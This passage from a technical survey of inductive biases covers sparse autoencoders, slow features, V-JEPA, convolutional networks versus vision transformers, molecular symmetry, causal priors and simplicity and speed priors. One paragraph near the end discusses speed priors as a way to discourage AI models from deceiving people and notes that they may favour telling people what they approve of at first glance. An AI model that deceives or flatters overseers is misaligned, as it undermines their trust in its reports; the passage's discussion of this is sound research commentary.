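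Another test is whether the features are useful. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's internal activity. If the features match real concepts, probes that use them should need fewer labelled examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes/no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page. They simulated a practitioner who used held-back data to pick the best of five standard kinds of probe, then added probes based on autoencoder features to the options.

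The extra option did not improve the average result, whether labels were plentiful, scarce or heavily skewed towards one answer. When labels were wrong or the texts were of a new kind, a probe on autoencoder features usually did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the raw activity. These results count seriously against the method, but they test the sparsity assumption only indirectly, because a linear probe trained on labels needs a concept to lie along some direction, however many other concepts are active.

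### Are the neurons already sparse?

The assumption may also hold without a second network to extract the features. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up too early on neurons, the hidden units in each layer's feed-forward block. He estimated that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, if we count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. The figure comes from preliminary checks and depends on how much weight is given to weak activity.

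His colleagues tested sparsity more directly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). For each token, they kept the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in every layer of a mixture-of-experts model and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 models and measured how many neurons each needs to stay within the same increase in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, which is still far more than the "few" causes of the 2013 list, and the number needed rose about twentyfold.

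A neuron that responds to many concepts may still add only one of them at a time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

### Slow features

Bengio and colleagues trace the temporal and spatial coherence entry to work by Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton in 1992. Becker and Hinton used random-dot stereograms, which are pairs of dot patterns, one for each eye, in which only the shift between the two patterns reveals depth. Two small networks looked at neighbouring patches, and training maximized

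½·log( variance of (a + b) / variance of (a − b) ),

where a and b are the two outputs. The dots in one patch reveal nothing about the dots in the next, but the surface has nearly the same depth in both. The networks could therefore agree only by computing depth, which they learned to do without labels.

Slow feature analysis, which Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski published in 2002, applies this idea to time. It looks for outputs y, computed from the current input alone, that minimize the average of

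(y(t+1) − y(t))².

Every output must have mean 0 and variance 1, and different outputs must be uncorrelated. Without the condition on variance, the best solution would be a constant, which never changes and contains no information, and dividing any output by ten would make it look a hundred times slower. The condition on correlations prevents the second output from being a copy of the first.

Suppose a camera records a ring of twelve pixels. An object covers one pixel at a time and moves around the ring by one pixel per frame. After ten rounds, the object changes from a blue cup to a red ball, or from a red ball to a blue cup. We can compare several candidate outputs after scaling each to mean 0 and variance 1.

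| Output | Average squared change per frame |
|---|---|
| Which object it is (+1 or −1) | 0.03 |
| Position, as √2·cos(30° × pixel number) | 0.27 |
| Position, as √2·sin(30° × pixel number) | 0.27 |
| Brightness of one pixel | 2.18 |

The identity of the object changes by 2 once in 120 frames, so its average squared change is 4/120, or about 0.03. For the position, the average is 2 − 2·cos(30°), or about 0.27, and no function of the position alone changes more slowly. The slowest outputs, which the learner finds from a film without labels, are therefore the identity and two coordinates that together give the position. Each raw pixel changes much faster.

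The assumption fails when the slowest factor is unimportant. If daylight faded gradually during the film, its brightness would rank above the identity of the object. Fast events, such as a ball bouncing, rank last even when they are the most important part of the film.

Slowness also explains complex cells in the visual cortex, which Olshausen and Field's method did not. Pietro Berkes and Wiskott (2005) applied slow feature analysis to short films made by moving a window across natural photographs. Many of the learned functions responded, as complex cells do, to an edge at a particular angle anywhere within a small area.

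### Predicting the representation of a video

Joint-embedding predictive models replace the requirement that features stay the same with the requirement that they be predictable. Slow feature analysis wants the representation z to satisfy z(t+1) ≈ z(t). A predictive model also learns a function P and wants

z(t+1) ≈ P(z(t)).

Slowness is the special case in which P returns its input unchanged. In the ring example, the object's position changes at every frame, but P can rotate the pair of position coordinates by 30 degrees and get the next pair exactly. P can also predict every pixel by shifting the picture one place, so prediction does not favour slow features over fast ones. Prediction does discourage the model from representing unpredictable things, such as camera noise. A model that predicts the pixels of future frames has to try to predict the noise too.

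The best-known models of this kind are Meta's V-JEPA series. Training hides large parts of a video, and an encoder network turns the visible parts into a representation. A predictor then estimates the representation of the hidden parts, some of which lie later in time. The target representations come from a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of the encoder's recent weights.

A constant representation would make prediction perfect, just as it would make features perfectly slow. V-JEPA avoids this solution in practice because no gradient flows through the copy, although the constant solution still has zero loss. Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun proposed a more explicit safeguard in *LeJEPA* (2025), a penalty that pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in all directions. The penalty has much the same purpose as the conditions on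 variance and correlation in slow feature analysis.

Quentin Garrido and colleagues (2025) used V-JEPA's prediction errors as a measure of surprise. They showed the model pairs of videos, one of them physically impossible, for example because an object vanished behind a screen. On one test, IntPhys, V-JEPA's error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs, while models that predict pixels did little better than chance.

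*V-JEPA 2* (Assran and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of video. A small classifier on top of the model's fixed representation reached 77.3% accuracy on Something-Something v2, where the right answer often depends on the direction of a movement. The researchers then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how the representation changes after a given action. To reach a goal shown in a picture, the system compares many sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the picture's representation. Robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. *V-JEPA 2.1* (2026), which also applies the training loss to the visible parts of the video, reports a further rise of 20 percentage points in grasping success.

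## Image recognition: assumptions built in or learned from data

The convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition until about 2020, has its main assumptions built into its architecture rather than its training objective. The vision transformer, its main rival since then, drops most of this built-in structure and has to learn it from data.

### Locality and weight sharing

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of the image, such as 3 × 3 pixels, and applies the same weights at every position. One such set of weights is called a filter. Using small patches assumes that nearby pixels are related (locality). Using the same weights everywhere (weight sharing) assumes that a useful pattern may appear anywhere in the image.

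A filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 subtracts the pixel on the left of each position from the pixel on the right. Applied to the row of pixels 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0, it gives 0, 1, 1, 0, −1 and −1 at the six inner positions. The positive numbers mark the left edge of the bright bar and the negative numbers mark the right edge. If the bar moves by one pixel, the outputs also move by one place. The filter has three weights however long the row is.

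The savings are large even for a small image. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. A layer that computes 64 features at every position has 65,536 outputs.

| Layer | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Fully connected: every output sees the whole image | 201,392,128 |
| Local: every output sees a 3 × 3 patch, with its own weights | 1,835,008 |
| Convolutional: 3 × 3 patches and shared weights | 1,792 |

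Locality divides the number of parameters by about 110, and weight sharing divides it by another 1,024.

A fully connected network starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours. If we shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, it would learn just as well as before, while a convolutional network would lose its advantage. Specifying the right arrangement of 1,024 pixels takes about 8,800 bits, but the rule "connect each unit to neighbouring pixels" is very short. Bengio and LeCun name the wiring of convolutional networks as a broad prior of this kind. LeCun and Denker make the same point with the optic-nerve example in the first section. They also claim that the genome could not hold an arbitrary wiring. This seems too strong, since a particular ordering of a million fibres takes about 18 million bits and the human genome holds about six billion, but their argument does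 not depend on it.

### Which assumption does the work?

Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, found that locality matters more for learning than weight sharing, although weight sharing looks more valuable when judged by parameter counts.

In a teacher-student setting, researchers choose the function that produces the right answers (the teacher) and study how fast a given learner (the student) approaches it. Here the teacher is a sum over patches of t neighbouring variables,

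f(x) = g(x₁, …, x_t) + g(x₂, …, x_(t+1)) + …,

where g is a random function. The student is a kernel machine that compares patches of s neighbouring variables instead of whole inputs, and it behaves like a very wide convolutional network with one hidden layer. A local student compares only patches at the same position. A convolutional student compares every patch of one input with every patch of the other, so anything it learns at one position applies at all of them.

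With P training examples, the student's error shrinks in proportion to

P^(−α/s),

where α measures how smooth g is. The formula requires the student's patches to be at least as large as the teacher's and g not to be too smooth for the student's kernel. The total number of input variables does not appear. For α = 1 and patches of three variables, halving the error takes eight times as many examples, whether the input has nine variables or a thousand. If each patch covers a whole input of nine variables, it takes 512 times as many, so the curse of dimensionality returns.

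The exponent follows from the student fitting slow waves before fast ones, like the networks with spectral bias. The number of waves with frequencies up to K in a patch of s variables grows as K^s, so P examples are enough for frequencies up to about P^(1/s). The faster part of the target remains as error, which falls as K^(−α). Substituting P^(1/s) for K gives the formula.

The exponent depends on the student's patch size because a student with unnecessarily large patches cannot detect that only some of the variables in them matter. If its patches are too small, its error levels off, however many examples it is given.

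Weight sharing leaves the exponent unchanged. A local student needs more examples than a convolutional one by a factor equal to the number of positions, because it has to learn the same function separately at each position. That factor can be large, but it doesn't grow with the dataset, while the advantage of locality does. This agrees with Poggio and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, in which small patches accounted for most of the benefit of convolution.

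The formula comes from a statistical physics method that is not fully rigorous, but simulations matched it closely, even with only a few hundred examples. On CIFAR-10, too, the error fell faster with smaller filters. The teacher is much simpler than a real image, though, because it adds up its patches without combining them into larger shapes. In his thesis, Favero extends the analysis to deep convolutional networks.

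### The vision transformer in 2020

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied a standard transformer to images with as few changes as possible. They cut each image into patches, for example of 16 × 16 pixels, and treated the patches like the words of a text. An image of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 196 such patches. In each layer, attention gives every patch information from all the others through a weighted average whose weights depend on the content of the patches. Even the first layer can therefore combine information from opposite corners of the image.

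Some structure is still built in, since each patch groups nearby pixels and the same weights process every patch. But the model has to learn how the patches are arranged. It adds a list of adjustable numbers, called a position embedding, to each patch. These numbers initially contain no information about which patches are neighbours.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained their models on three collections of labelled photographs, then fine-tuned them by continuing the training on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test photographs that each model classified correctly. For comparison, it includes the convolutional network that Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) had trained on the same collections in *Big Transfer (BiT)*.

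| Pre-training images | Transformer, 86 million parameters | Transformer, 307 million | Transformer, 632 million | Convolutional, 928 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 77.9 | 76.5 | not tested | 81.3 |
| 14 million (ImageNet-21k) | 84.0 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| 303 million (JFT-300M) | 84.2 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 87.5 |

On the smallest collection, the convolutional network was 3.4 points ahead of the best transformer, and the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one. On the largest collection, the biggest transformer was slightly ahead. With higher-resolution images and averaged weights, it reached 88.55% accuracy, using about a quarter of the convolutional network's pre-training computation.

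The collections differ in content as well as size, so another experiment, which used random subsets of JFT-300M, better isolates the effect of size. A small transformer did much worse than a convolutional network requiring similar computation when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million or more.

The trained transformers learned some of the structure that the architecture left out. Patches that were close together, or in the same row or column, had similar position embeddings. Building two-dimensional coordinates into the model did not help. In a test with five labelled images per class, accuracy was 64.0% with such coordinates and 64.2% without them. A model with no position information still reached 61.4%, so most of the accuracy came from what the patches contained. In the early layers, some attention heads used only nearby patches, much as a convolution does,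 while others used the whole image.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". Later work supports a weaker claim, because convolutional networks also improved with more data and better training. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) found that a modernized convolutional network, ConvNeXt, did as well as or better than similar-sized transformers after pre-training on ImageNet-21k. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues pre-trained convolutional networks on JFT-4B, a larger collection than JFT-300M. These networks matched the reported results of vision transformers with similar computing budgets, and the best reached 90.4% on ImageNet. These results suggest that convolution is not a handicap at scale.

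Combining the designs reduced the need for data. *CoAtNet* (2021), a hybrid of convolution and attention, scored 88.56% after pre-training on ImageNet-21k, matching the best transformer's result with 23 times less data. The thesis *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes another solution, DeiT, a transformer that learned partly from the predictions of a trained convolutional network. DeiT got its convolutional assumptions from these training targets rather than from its architecture, just as TabPFN gets its assumptions from the generated tables.

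### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In recent comparisons, the choice between convolution and attention usually matters less than pre-training. Graemer and Di Caprio (2026), in *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*, trained networks of both kinds on microscope images of single cells under matched conditions. They did not let cells from the same original image appear in both the training and test data, an overlap that could have inflated the scores.

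| Network | Random starting weights | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (EfficientNet-B5) | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Transformer (ViT-B/16) | 87.8% | 90.5% |

The best pre-trained transformer, which used smaller patches, scored 91.3%, almost the same as the best convolutional network. Even the smallest pre-trained network scored 90.0%, beating the much larger ones that started from random weights. Graemer and Di Caprio suggest that some earlier studies favoured convolutional networks because they did not give transformers the same pre-training.

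Medical images give similar results. On 4,000 photographs of the digestive tract, *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found a difference of 0.43 percentage points. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) reports four comparisons on chest X-rays in which ConvNeXt beat a similar transformer by 0.2 to 0.6 ROC-AUC points.

Networks can also learn from pre-trained networks with different built-in assumptions. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a transformer with seven billion parameters. It learned from about 1.7 billion unlabelled images, according to *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026). The model's developers then trained smaller transformers and ConvNeXt networks to imitate it.

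Built-in structure still helps when data or training time are limited. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) added information about the layout of the image to vision transformers. The gains were marginal for large models with plenty of data, but substantial for models fine-tuned on little data, even those with hundreds of millions of parameters. *Neural Networks for Predicting Permeability Tensors of 2D Porous Media* (2025) found that transformers needed much longer training than convolutional networks to predict how easily fluid flows through a porous material.

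Locality is not always the right assumption, though. On the ARC puzzles from the section on very deep networks, *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) reports that transformers consistently beat convolutional networks at three model sizes. Many of these puzzles may depend on relations between distant parts of a grid.

### The bitter lesson and exact symmetries

Some researchers regard built-in structure mainly as a substitute for data. They usually cite Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. According to the summary in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025), methods that encode such structure often lose in the long run because large models can learn it themselves. On this view, structure can even be a drawback, since it takes effort to design for each new problem and may exclude better solutions that nobody anticipated. Other researchers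 reply that structure still helps when data are scarce or a symmetry holds exactly.

The results of Favero and colleagues suggest how to test these views. A large enough dataset can replace an assumption that only reduces the number of examples needed by a constant factor, as weight sharing does. But if an assumption changes the exponent of the learning curve, as locality does, its advantage grows with the size of the dataset.

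Molecules are a good test case because their symmetry under rotation is exact. If the whole molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the force on each atom rotates with it. Photographs don't have this exact symmetry, since the sky is usually at the top. Chemists want to predict a molecule's energy and forces from its atoms' elements and positions. Quantum calculations can do this but are slow, so researchers train networks on their results.

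A network can have this property built in. Suppose two atoms are at positions x₁ and x₂, a distance r apart, and the network computes the force on the first atom as

F = h(r)·(x₁ − x₂),

where it learns only the function h. Rotating the molecule does not change r, and it turns x₁ − x₂ by exactly the right amount, so F is correct for every orientation as soon as it is correct for one. A network without this structure has to learn from examples how forces turn.

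Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules. The loss fell as a power of the number of examples and of the amount of computation, with different exponents for each kind of network. The table uses these exponents to show how many times more data or computation each kind needs to halve the loss. The data column applies when the network is large enough for data to be the only limit.

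| Network | Built-in geometry | Data | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | None | 9.4 times | 130 times |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 5.9 times | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 4.0 times | 15 times |
| eSEN | More detailed quantities that rotate with the molecule | 2.5 times | 5.6 times |

These results contradict the view that scale makes built-in symmetry unnecessary. The effects are also larger than simple theory predicts. It takes 3n numbers to give the positions of n atoms, and a rotation accounts for only three of them, so removing rotations should hardly change the difficulty of a large problem.

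Symmetry may not be the only cause, because the networks also differ in other ways, such as how many atoms they process together. eSEN's exponent improved further when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh gave it finer geometric quantities, although every version of eSEN was already built to respect rotations. Some of the gain therefore comes from a richer description of the geometry.

They also tried to teach the MPNN the symmetry by training it on each molecule and five randomly rotated copies of it. This multiplied the computation by six but left the exponent for computation unchanged. When they used only 1% of the molecules and repeated them 100 times, the network needed rotated copies to avoid overfitting, and its gap to eSEN still grew with more computation.

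Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, were more optimistic about learning structure from data. They gave an ordinary transformer each atom's raw coordinates and element, with no built-in symmetry and no rule about which atoms interact. On some measures, the billion-parameter model predicted energies and forces about as accurately as an eSEN network with the same training data and computing budget.

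The transformer had also learned physical regularities that researchers usually build in. In its early layers, the attention between two atoms fell roughly in proportion to the inverse square of their distance, as electrostatic forces do. It dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), about where designers of other networks cut off interactions by hand. In later layers, atoms with few neighbours attended to more distant ones, whereas a fixed cut-off treats all atoms alike.

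Kreiman and colleagues tested whether attention can reflect the true law by inventing energies that fell as 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴ with the distance r between two atoms. Even in small models, attention fell faster with distance when the energy did, and its exponents came closer to the true ones as the models and datasets grew.

The two studies are compatible. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out plain transformers because training became unstable when they scaled them up, so the unconstrained network they did test may have been a weak example. Kreiman and colleagues' comparison with eSEN used one computing budget, so it does not show whether the gap would grow or shrink with a larger one. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also cite work by Brehmer and colleagues, in which networks without built-in symmetry matched symmetric ones after enough training on rotated copies.

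Even when two networks are equally accurate on average, only one with built-in symmetry is guaranteed to give consistent answers for the same molecule in different orientations. *Equivariant Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) compared versions of a model with and without this symmetry. With plenty of data, the version without it was sometimes just as accurate or more so, but its uncertainty estimates changed more when the researchers rotated the molecules.

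On small problems, building in a known symmetry still works better than learning it from data. *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026) compared networks of about equal size on a physics task with an exact rotational symmetry. Training on rotated copies of the data improved the ordinary networks, but the best of them still had a larger error than the worst result from a network with only quarter-turn symmetry built in.

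## Later lists: causes, reasoning, simplicity and speed

Most entries on the 2013 list are assumptions about the world, such as that causes are independent or change slowly. Some later lists replaced independent causes with causes that influence each other, and others added assumptions about the learned rule itself, such as that it has a short description or runs quickly.

### Two lists from 2016

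Ridgeway's *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning* (2016) focuses on one entry in the 2013 list, the assumption of multiple factors. Ridgeway separates unsupervised biases, which are assumptions about the data, from supervised biases, which are labels or other hints that a person adds. The unsupervised biases concern how a factor's values are distributed, which changes should leave a factor unaffected, and how factors combine to produce an observation. Ridgeway keeps sparsity and hierarchy from the 2013 list but omits general assumptions such as smoothness and clustering. The supervised biases turned out to be important, since Locatello and colleagues later proved that unlabelled data alone cannot identify the factors.

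Ridgeway also points out that real factors are often not independent. Facial hair and gender are related, so a model that treats them as independent generates bearded women as often as bearded men. Whether this is a fault depends on the task. For example, a program that checks identities should ignore the style of glasses a person usually wears, because an impostor can wear the same style.

The textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville (2016) stays closer to the 2013 list. It adds linearity, the assumption that some relationships are linear, which lets a learner predict far from its data. Linearity differs from smoothness because a linear function with large weights can change a lot over a short distance. The textbook also replaces the semi-supervised entry with a more general one, that the factors in a representation should be causes of the observed data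 rather than effects of it. If the label is one of those causes, as with handwritten digits, unlabelled data help a learner predict it.

### Assumptions about reasoning

In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), Goyal and Bengio observe that networks did well on new examples that resembled their training data, but people also cope with situations unlike any they have seen. They attribute this human ability to slow, conscious reasoning and list the assumptions that such reasoning may rely on. They count depth, distributed representations and learning from unlabelled data among the biases that networks already have. They reject the assumption that high-level concepts are fully independent, because a scene with a table is more likely to contain a chair.

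They instead assume that each dependency involves only a few variables. The sentence "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" mentions very few things but makes a strong prediction. No comparable rule predicts one pixel of a photograph from three others, so the assumption holds only for a suitable representation. When it holds, a learner has much less to learn. A full table of probabilities for ten yes/no variables has 1,023 independent entries. If each variable has at most two direct causes among the others, and there are no causal loops, 40 numbers are enough.

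Goyal and Bengio also assume that knowledge consists of reusable pieces. For example, the rule "if X is a person and X is hungry, X looks for food" applies to people the learner has never encountered, while "if John is hungry, he looks for food" applies only to John. Attention can help a network apply the general rule by selecting which object takes the place of X.

Another assumption on these lists is that high-level variables play a causal role. Altitude affects temperature, but heating a village does not change its altitude. Data from a single country cannot show which variable is the cause. Suppose half of a country's weather stations are on mountains, where 80% of days are cold, and half are in valleys, where 20% are. One model stores the share of stations on mountains and the share of cold days at each kind of station. Another stores the share of cold readings (50%) and the chances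 that a cold reading and a warm reading come from a mountain (80% and 20%). Both models fit the data perfectly.

In another country, only 10% of the stations are on mountains. In the causal model, one number changes, from 50% to 10%. In the reversed model, all three numbers change. Now 26% of readings are cold, and the chance that a reading comes from a mountain falls to 31% for cold readings and 3% for warm ones. Goyal and Bengio describe a 2019 experiment that used this difference to find which way the causation runs. After a change in the cause, the model with the right direction adapted faster. The advantage was clearest after about 10 to 30 new examples and disappeared with plenty of data.

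The weather example also illustrates the assumption that a change in the world usually affects few mechanisms. Goyal and Bengio mention someone locking a few doors in a labyrinth, which may completely change the best route. With ten doors, a learner that stores a map can record the ten door states and plan a new route, while a learner that memorizes routes needs one for each of the 1,024 combinations of open and locked doors.

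### What transformers learned without special parts

Goyal and Bengio argued that larger datasets and more computation were important but insufficient without additional inductive biases. They proposed building these into networks, for instance as separate modules that communicate through a narrow channel. The large language models that followed mostly remained general-purpose transformers, yet they learned to solve long problems in mathematics and programming, so much of the reasoning that Goyal and Bengio had in mind did not require special modules. However, Goyal and Bengio counted attention, the main component of transformers, as a useful bias, and they accepted that larger networks could help.

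The assumptions have held up better than the proposed modules. Transformers can learn to track separate factors even though nothing in their architecture requires it, and looped transformers benefit from reusing layers. These results suggest that separate factors and reusable operations are useful, and that training can find at least some of this structure by itself.

TabPFN learns causal assumptions from its training data, which consists of tables generated by random causal graphs. Changing conditions are still difficult for such models, although adding shifts to the generated tables has helped. Goyal and Bengio had already connected assumptions with data, describing inductive biases as "training data in disguise". They also expected good biases to help less on very large datasets, so learning a new task from a few examples is a better test of their list than average accuracy.

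Goldblum and colleagues recommend keeping the set of possible functions large and adding only a soft preference among them. For example, they fitted high-degree polynomials with a penalty that grew with the square of each term's degree. These did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial when data were scarce and about as well as an unrestricted high-degree one when data were plentiful.

### Description length

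That penalty is a crude simplicity prior. The 2013 list includes simple dependencies between factors, but not the simplicity of the whole rule. The usual measure of simplicity is description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs it.

A function can have a short description even if its output changes often. Listing the parity of every 20-bit input takes 1,048,576 bits, but the expression "sum(x) % 2", which gives the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 2, has ten characters, or 80 bits. Similarly, "sin(1000*x)" has eleven characters, although the function crosses zero 1,999 times between 0 and 2π and a Gaussian kernel machine would need at least 1,000 bumps to represent it.

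Functions with short descriptions are rare. There are far fewer short programs than lists of answers, so at most one in 512 lists has a description at least ten bits shorter than the list itself. A common simplicity prior gives a rule with a K-bit description a probability proportional to 2^(−K), so each additional bit halves the probability.

A short description also limits overfitting. For a rule with a description of K bits, Goldblum and colleagues use the bound

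error on new examples ≤ training error + √((K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the last term is 2.7 percentage points for a rule of 100 bits and 26 points for one of 10,000 bits. A rule can also be too simple. For hard problems that have resisted solution for decades, *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions, which probably rely on superficial features of the training data.

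### Do neural networks prefer simple functions?

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured which functions neural networks tend to compute before any training in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Their networks had seven yes/no inputs and ten layers of 40 units. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each network's function can be written as a string of 128 yes/no answers, and there are 2^128 such strings. The researchers drew 100 million sets of random weights and recorded the string that each produced. They estimated each string's complexity with a method from file compression that looks for repeated patterns.

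The probability that the networks would produce a given string roughly halved with each additional bit of complexity. Because the number of strings roughly doubles with each additional bit, the networks were about equally likely to produce a string at any level of complexity, whereas a string chosen at random is almost always complex.

A slightly weaker preference for simple strings can upset this balance. With tanh units, Mingard and colleagues could weaken the preference by drawing the weights from a wider distribution. The simplest strings were then still about 10^25 times as probable as the average string, but that was not enough to offset the greater number of complex strings. If the probability falls as 2^(−0.8K) instead of 2^(−K), for example, all strings with a complexity of 60 bits are together 1,024 times as probable as all those with 10 bits.

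Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 answers and tested them on the rest. The networks with the stronger preference made far fewer errors on simple targets. Their advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and both kinds did badly on very complex targets. A learner with no preference did no better than guessing. Because the researchers varied the preference itself, their results are stronger evidence that it helps networks generalize than earlier findings that networks both prefer simple functions and generalize well. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a wider spread of starting weights also increased the error, but those systems were too large for the full analysis.

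Goldblum and colleagues found a similar preference in language models. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas, and this preference was stronger in its larger versions. Because GPT-3 might have learned the preference from text, which contains many simple sequences, they also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random weights. These models generated the simplest ten-symbol sequences, such as a single repeated symbol, exponentially more often than complex ones. Training made the preference stronger.

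The strength of the preference for simplicity may depend on the architecture. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers and plain networks on parities of about half the input bits, some with wrong labels. The transformers were less affected by wrong labels and overfitted less easily, but they often failed to learn long parities even with more data, whereas the plain networks improved steadily as data was added. Paren attributes both differences to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. But the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the architecture may not be the only cause.

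### Simple in which language?

Networks' preference for simplicity makes long parities hard to learn, even though long parities have very short programs, because their preference is not for short programs. The thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) studies simplified networks that correspond exactly to formulas in disjunctive normal form. Such a formula is a list of conditions joined by "or", where each condition joins single bits or their negations by "and". The networks favour functions with short formulas of this kind, and penalizing large weights during training strengthens the preference.

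Parity has no short formula in this form. A condition that leaves out a bit gives the same answer whether that bit is 0 or 1, but changing any bit changes the parity. Every condition must therefore include all the bits, so it covers only one input. For seven bits, the formula needs 64 conditions with seven parts each, the longest that any function of seven bits requires.

A simplicity prior can also give different predictions depending on the language used to write the rules. In the three-bit problem from the first section, four rules fit the six known answers. In a language with a symbol s for the number of 1s, the shortest of them are "s > 1" and "s = 2", and both give yes on 110. In a language with only the separate bits a, b and c and the words "and", "or" and "not", the shortest is "c and (a or b)", which gives no.

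The usual reply is the invariance theorem. A program in one language can run in another if an interpreter comes first, so the two description lengths differ by at most the length of the interpreter. This difference is negligible for a very long sequence, but an interpreter may take thousands of bits, and the complete answers to the three-bit problem take only eight. Sterkenburg (2026) adds in *Solomonoff induction* that the difference can be as large as we like for any particular sequence if we are free to choose the languages.

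Sterkenburg examines the method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, which gives weight to every computable pattern and favours those with short programs. It eventually learns to predict any sequence that a program can generate. Sterkenburg argues that this guarantee comes from giving every pattern some weight, not from giving simple ones more. No computer can run the method exactly, and every predictor that a computer can run fails on some computable sequence. We can construct such a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step and choosing a bit to which it gave at most 50%. A program can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns it.

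Sterkenburg therefore doubts Mingard and colleagues' suggestion that Solomonoff's theory might explain why networks generalize. Every computable predictor favours short descriptions in some language, so a preference for simplicity means little until we know how simplicity is measured. Mingard and colleagues report that other measures of complexity gave similar results, and Paren expects most measures to agree except on specially constructed functions. Parity is one such function. The bound on overfitting has the same weakness, because it holds for any language, however strange, that is fixed before the data arrive. Sterkenburg accepts that the measured preference may be important, but the useful question is which kinds of data it suits.

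### Speed

A speed prior favours rules that take little computation. It can conflict with simplicity, because a short program may run for a long time. For example, suppose a label is the parity of an unknown subset of d bits, and there are enough error-free examples to identify the subset. A short program can find it by trying all 2^d subsets. Solving linear equations takes a longer program but only about d³ steps. For 20 bits, that is about 8,000 steps, compared with about a million subsets to try.

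Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, published in 2002, penalizes both program length and running time. Roughly, doubling the running time lowers a program's prior probability as much as adding one bit to its length. For 20 bits, the equation solver's speed offsets only about 7 bits of additional length, less than one character, so the prior probably still favors the slow program. For 10,000 bits, it offsets about 9,960 bits, or some 1,200 characters, so the prior strongly favors the equation solver.

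A rule can also be fast but long. A stored table of the parities of all 20-bit strings gives each answer in a single step but takes about a million bits. Ordinary networks use the same number of layers for every input, which puts a fixed limit on their computation. Goldblum and colleagues point out that this prevents transformers from carrying out many simple algorithms that would generalize well. Looped models loosen the limit by allowing more passes through the same layers. Adaptive computation time, which Alex Graves proposed in 2016, lets a network learn how many steps to take on each input and penalizes each step.

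Some AI safety researchers have considered speed priors as a way to discourage deception, because working out a convincing lie may take more computation than reporting what the model knows. But the same prior could favour other bad behaviour, because working out what people will approve of at first glance may take less computation than working out what they would want after careful thought.

### Stability

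A stability prior favours solutions that keep working after small disturbances. Smoothness concerns small changes to the input, whereas stability can also concern changes to the network itself. Dropout, a common training method, switches off randomly chosen units at each step, so the network cannot rely on any single one. Adversarial training trains the network on inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes.

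A simplicity prior would favour the sawtooth network, but a stability prior would count heavily against it. The network has a very short description because it repeats one fold ten times. Each fold also doubles small errors, so an error of 0.001 after the first fold can grow to about 0.5 after the tenth, which is half the height of a tooth.
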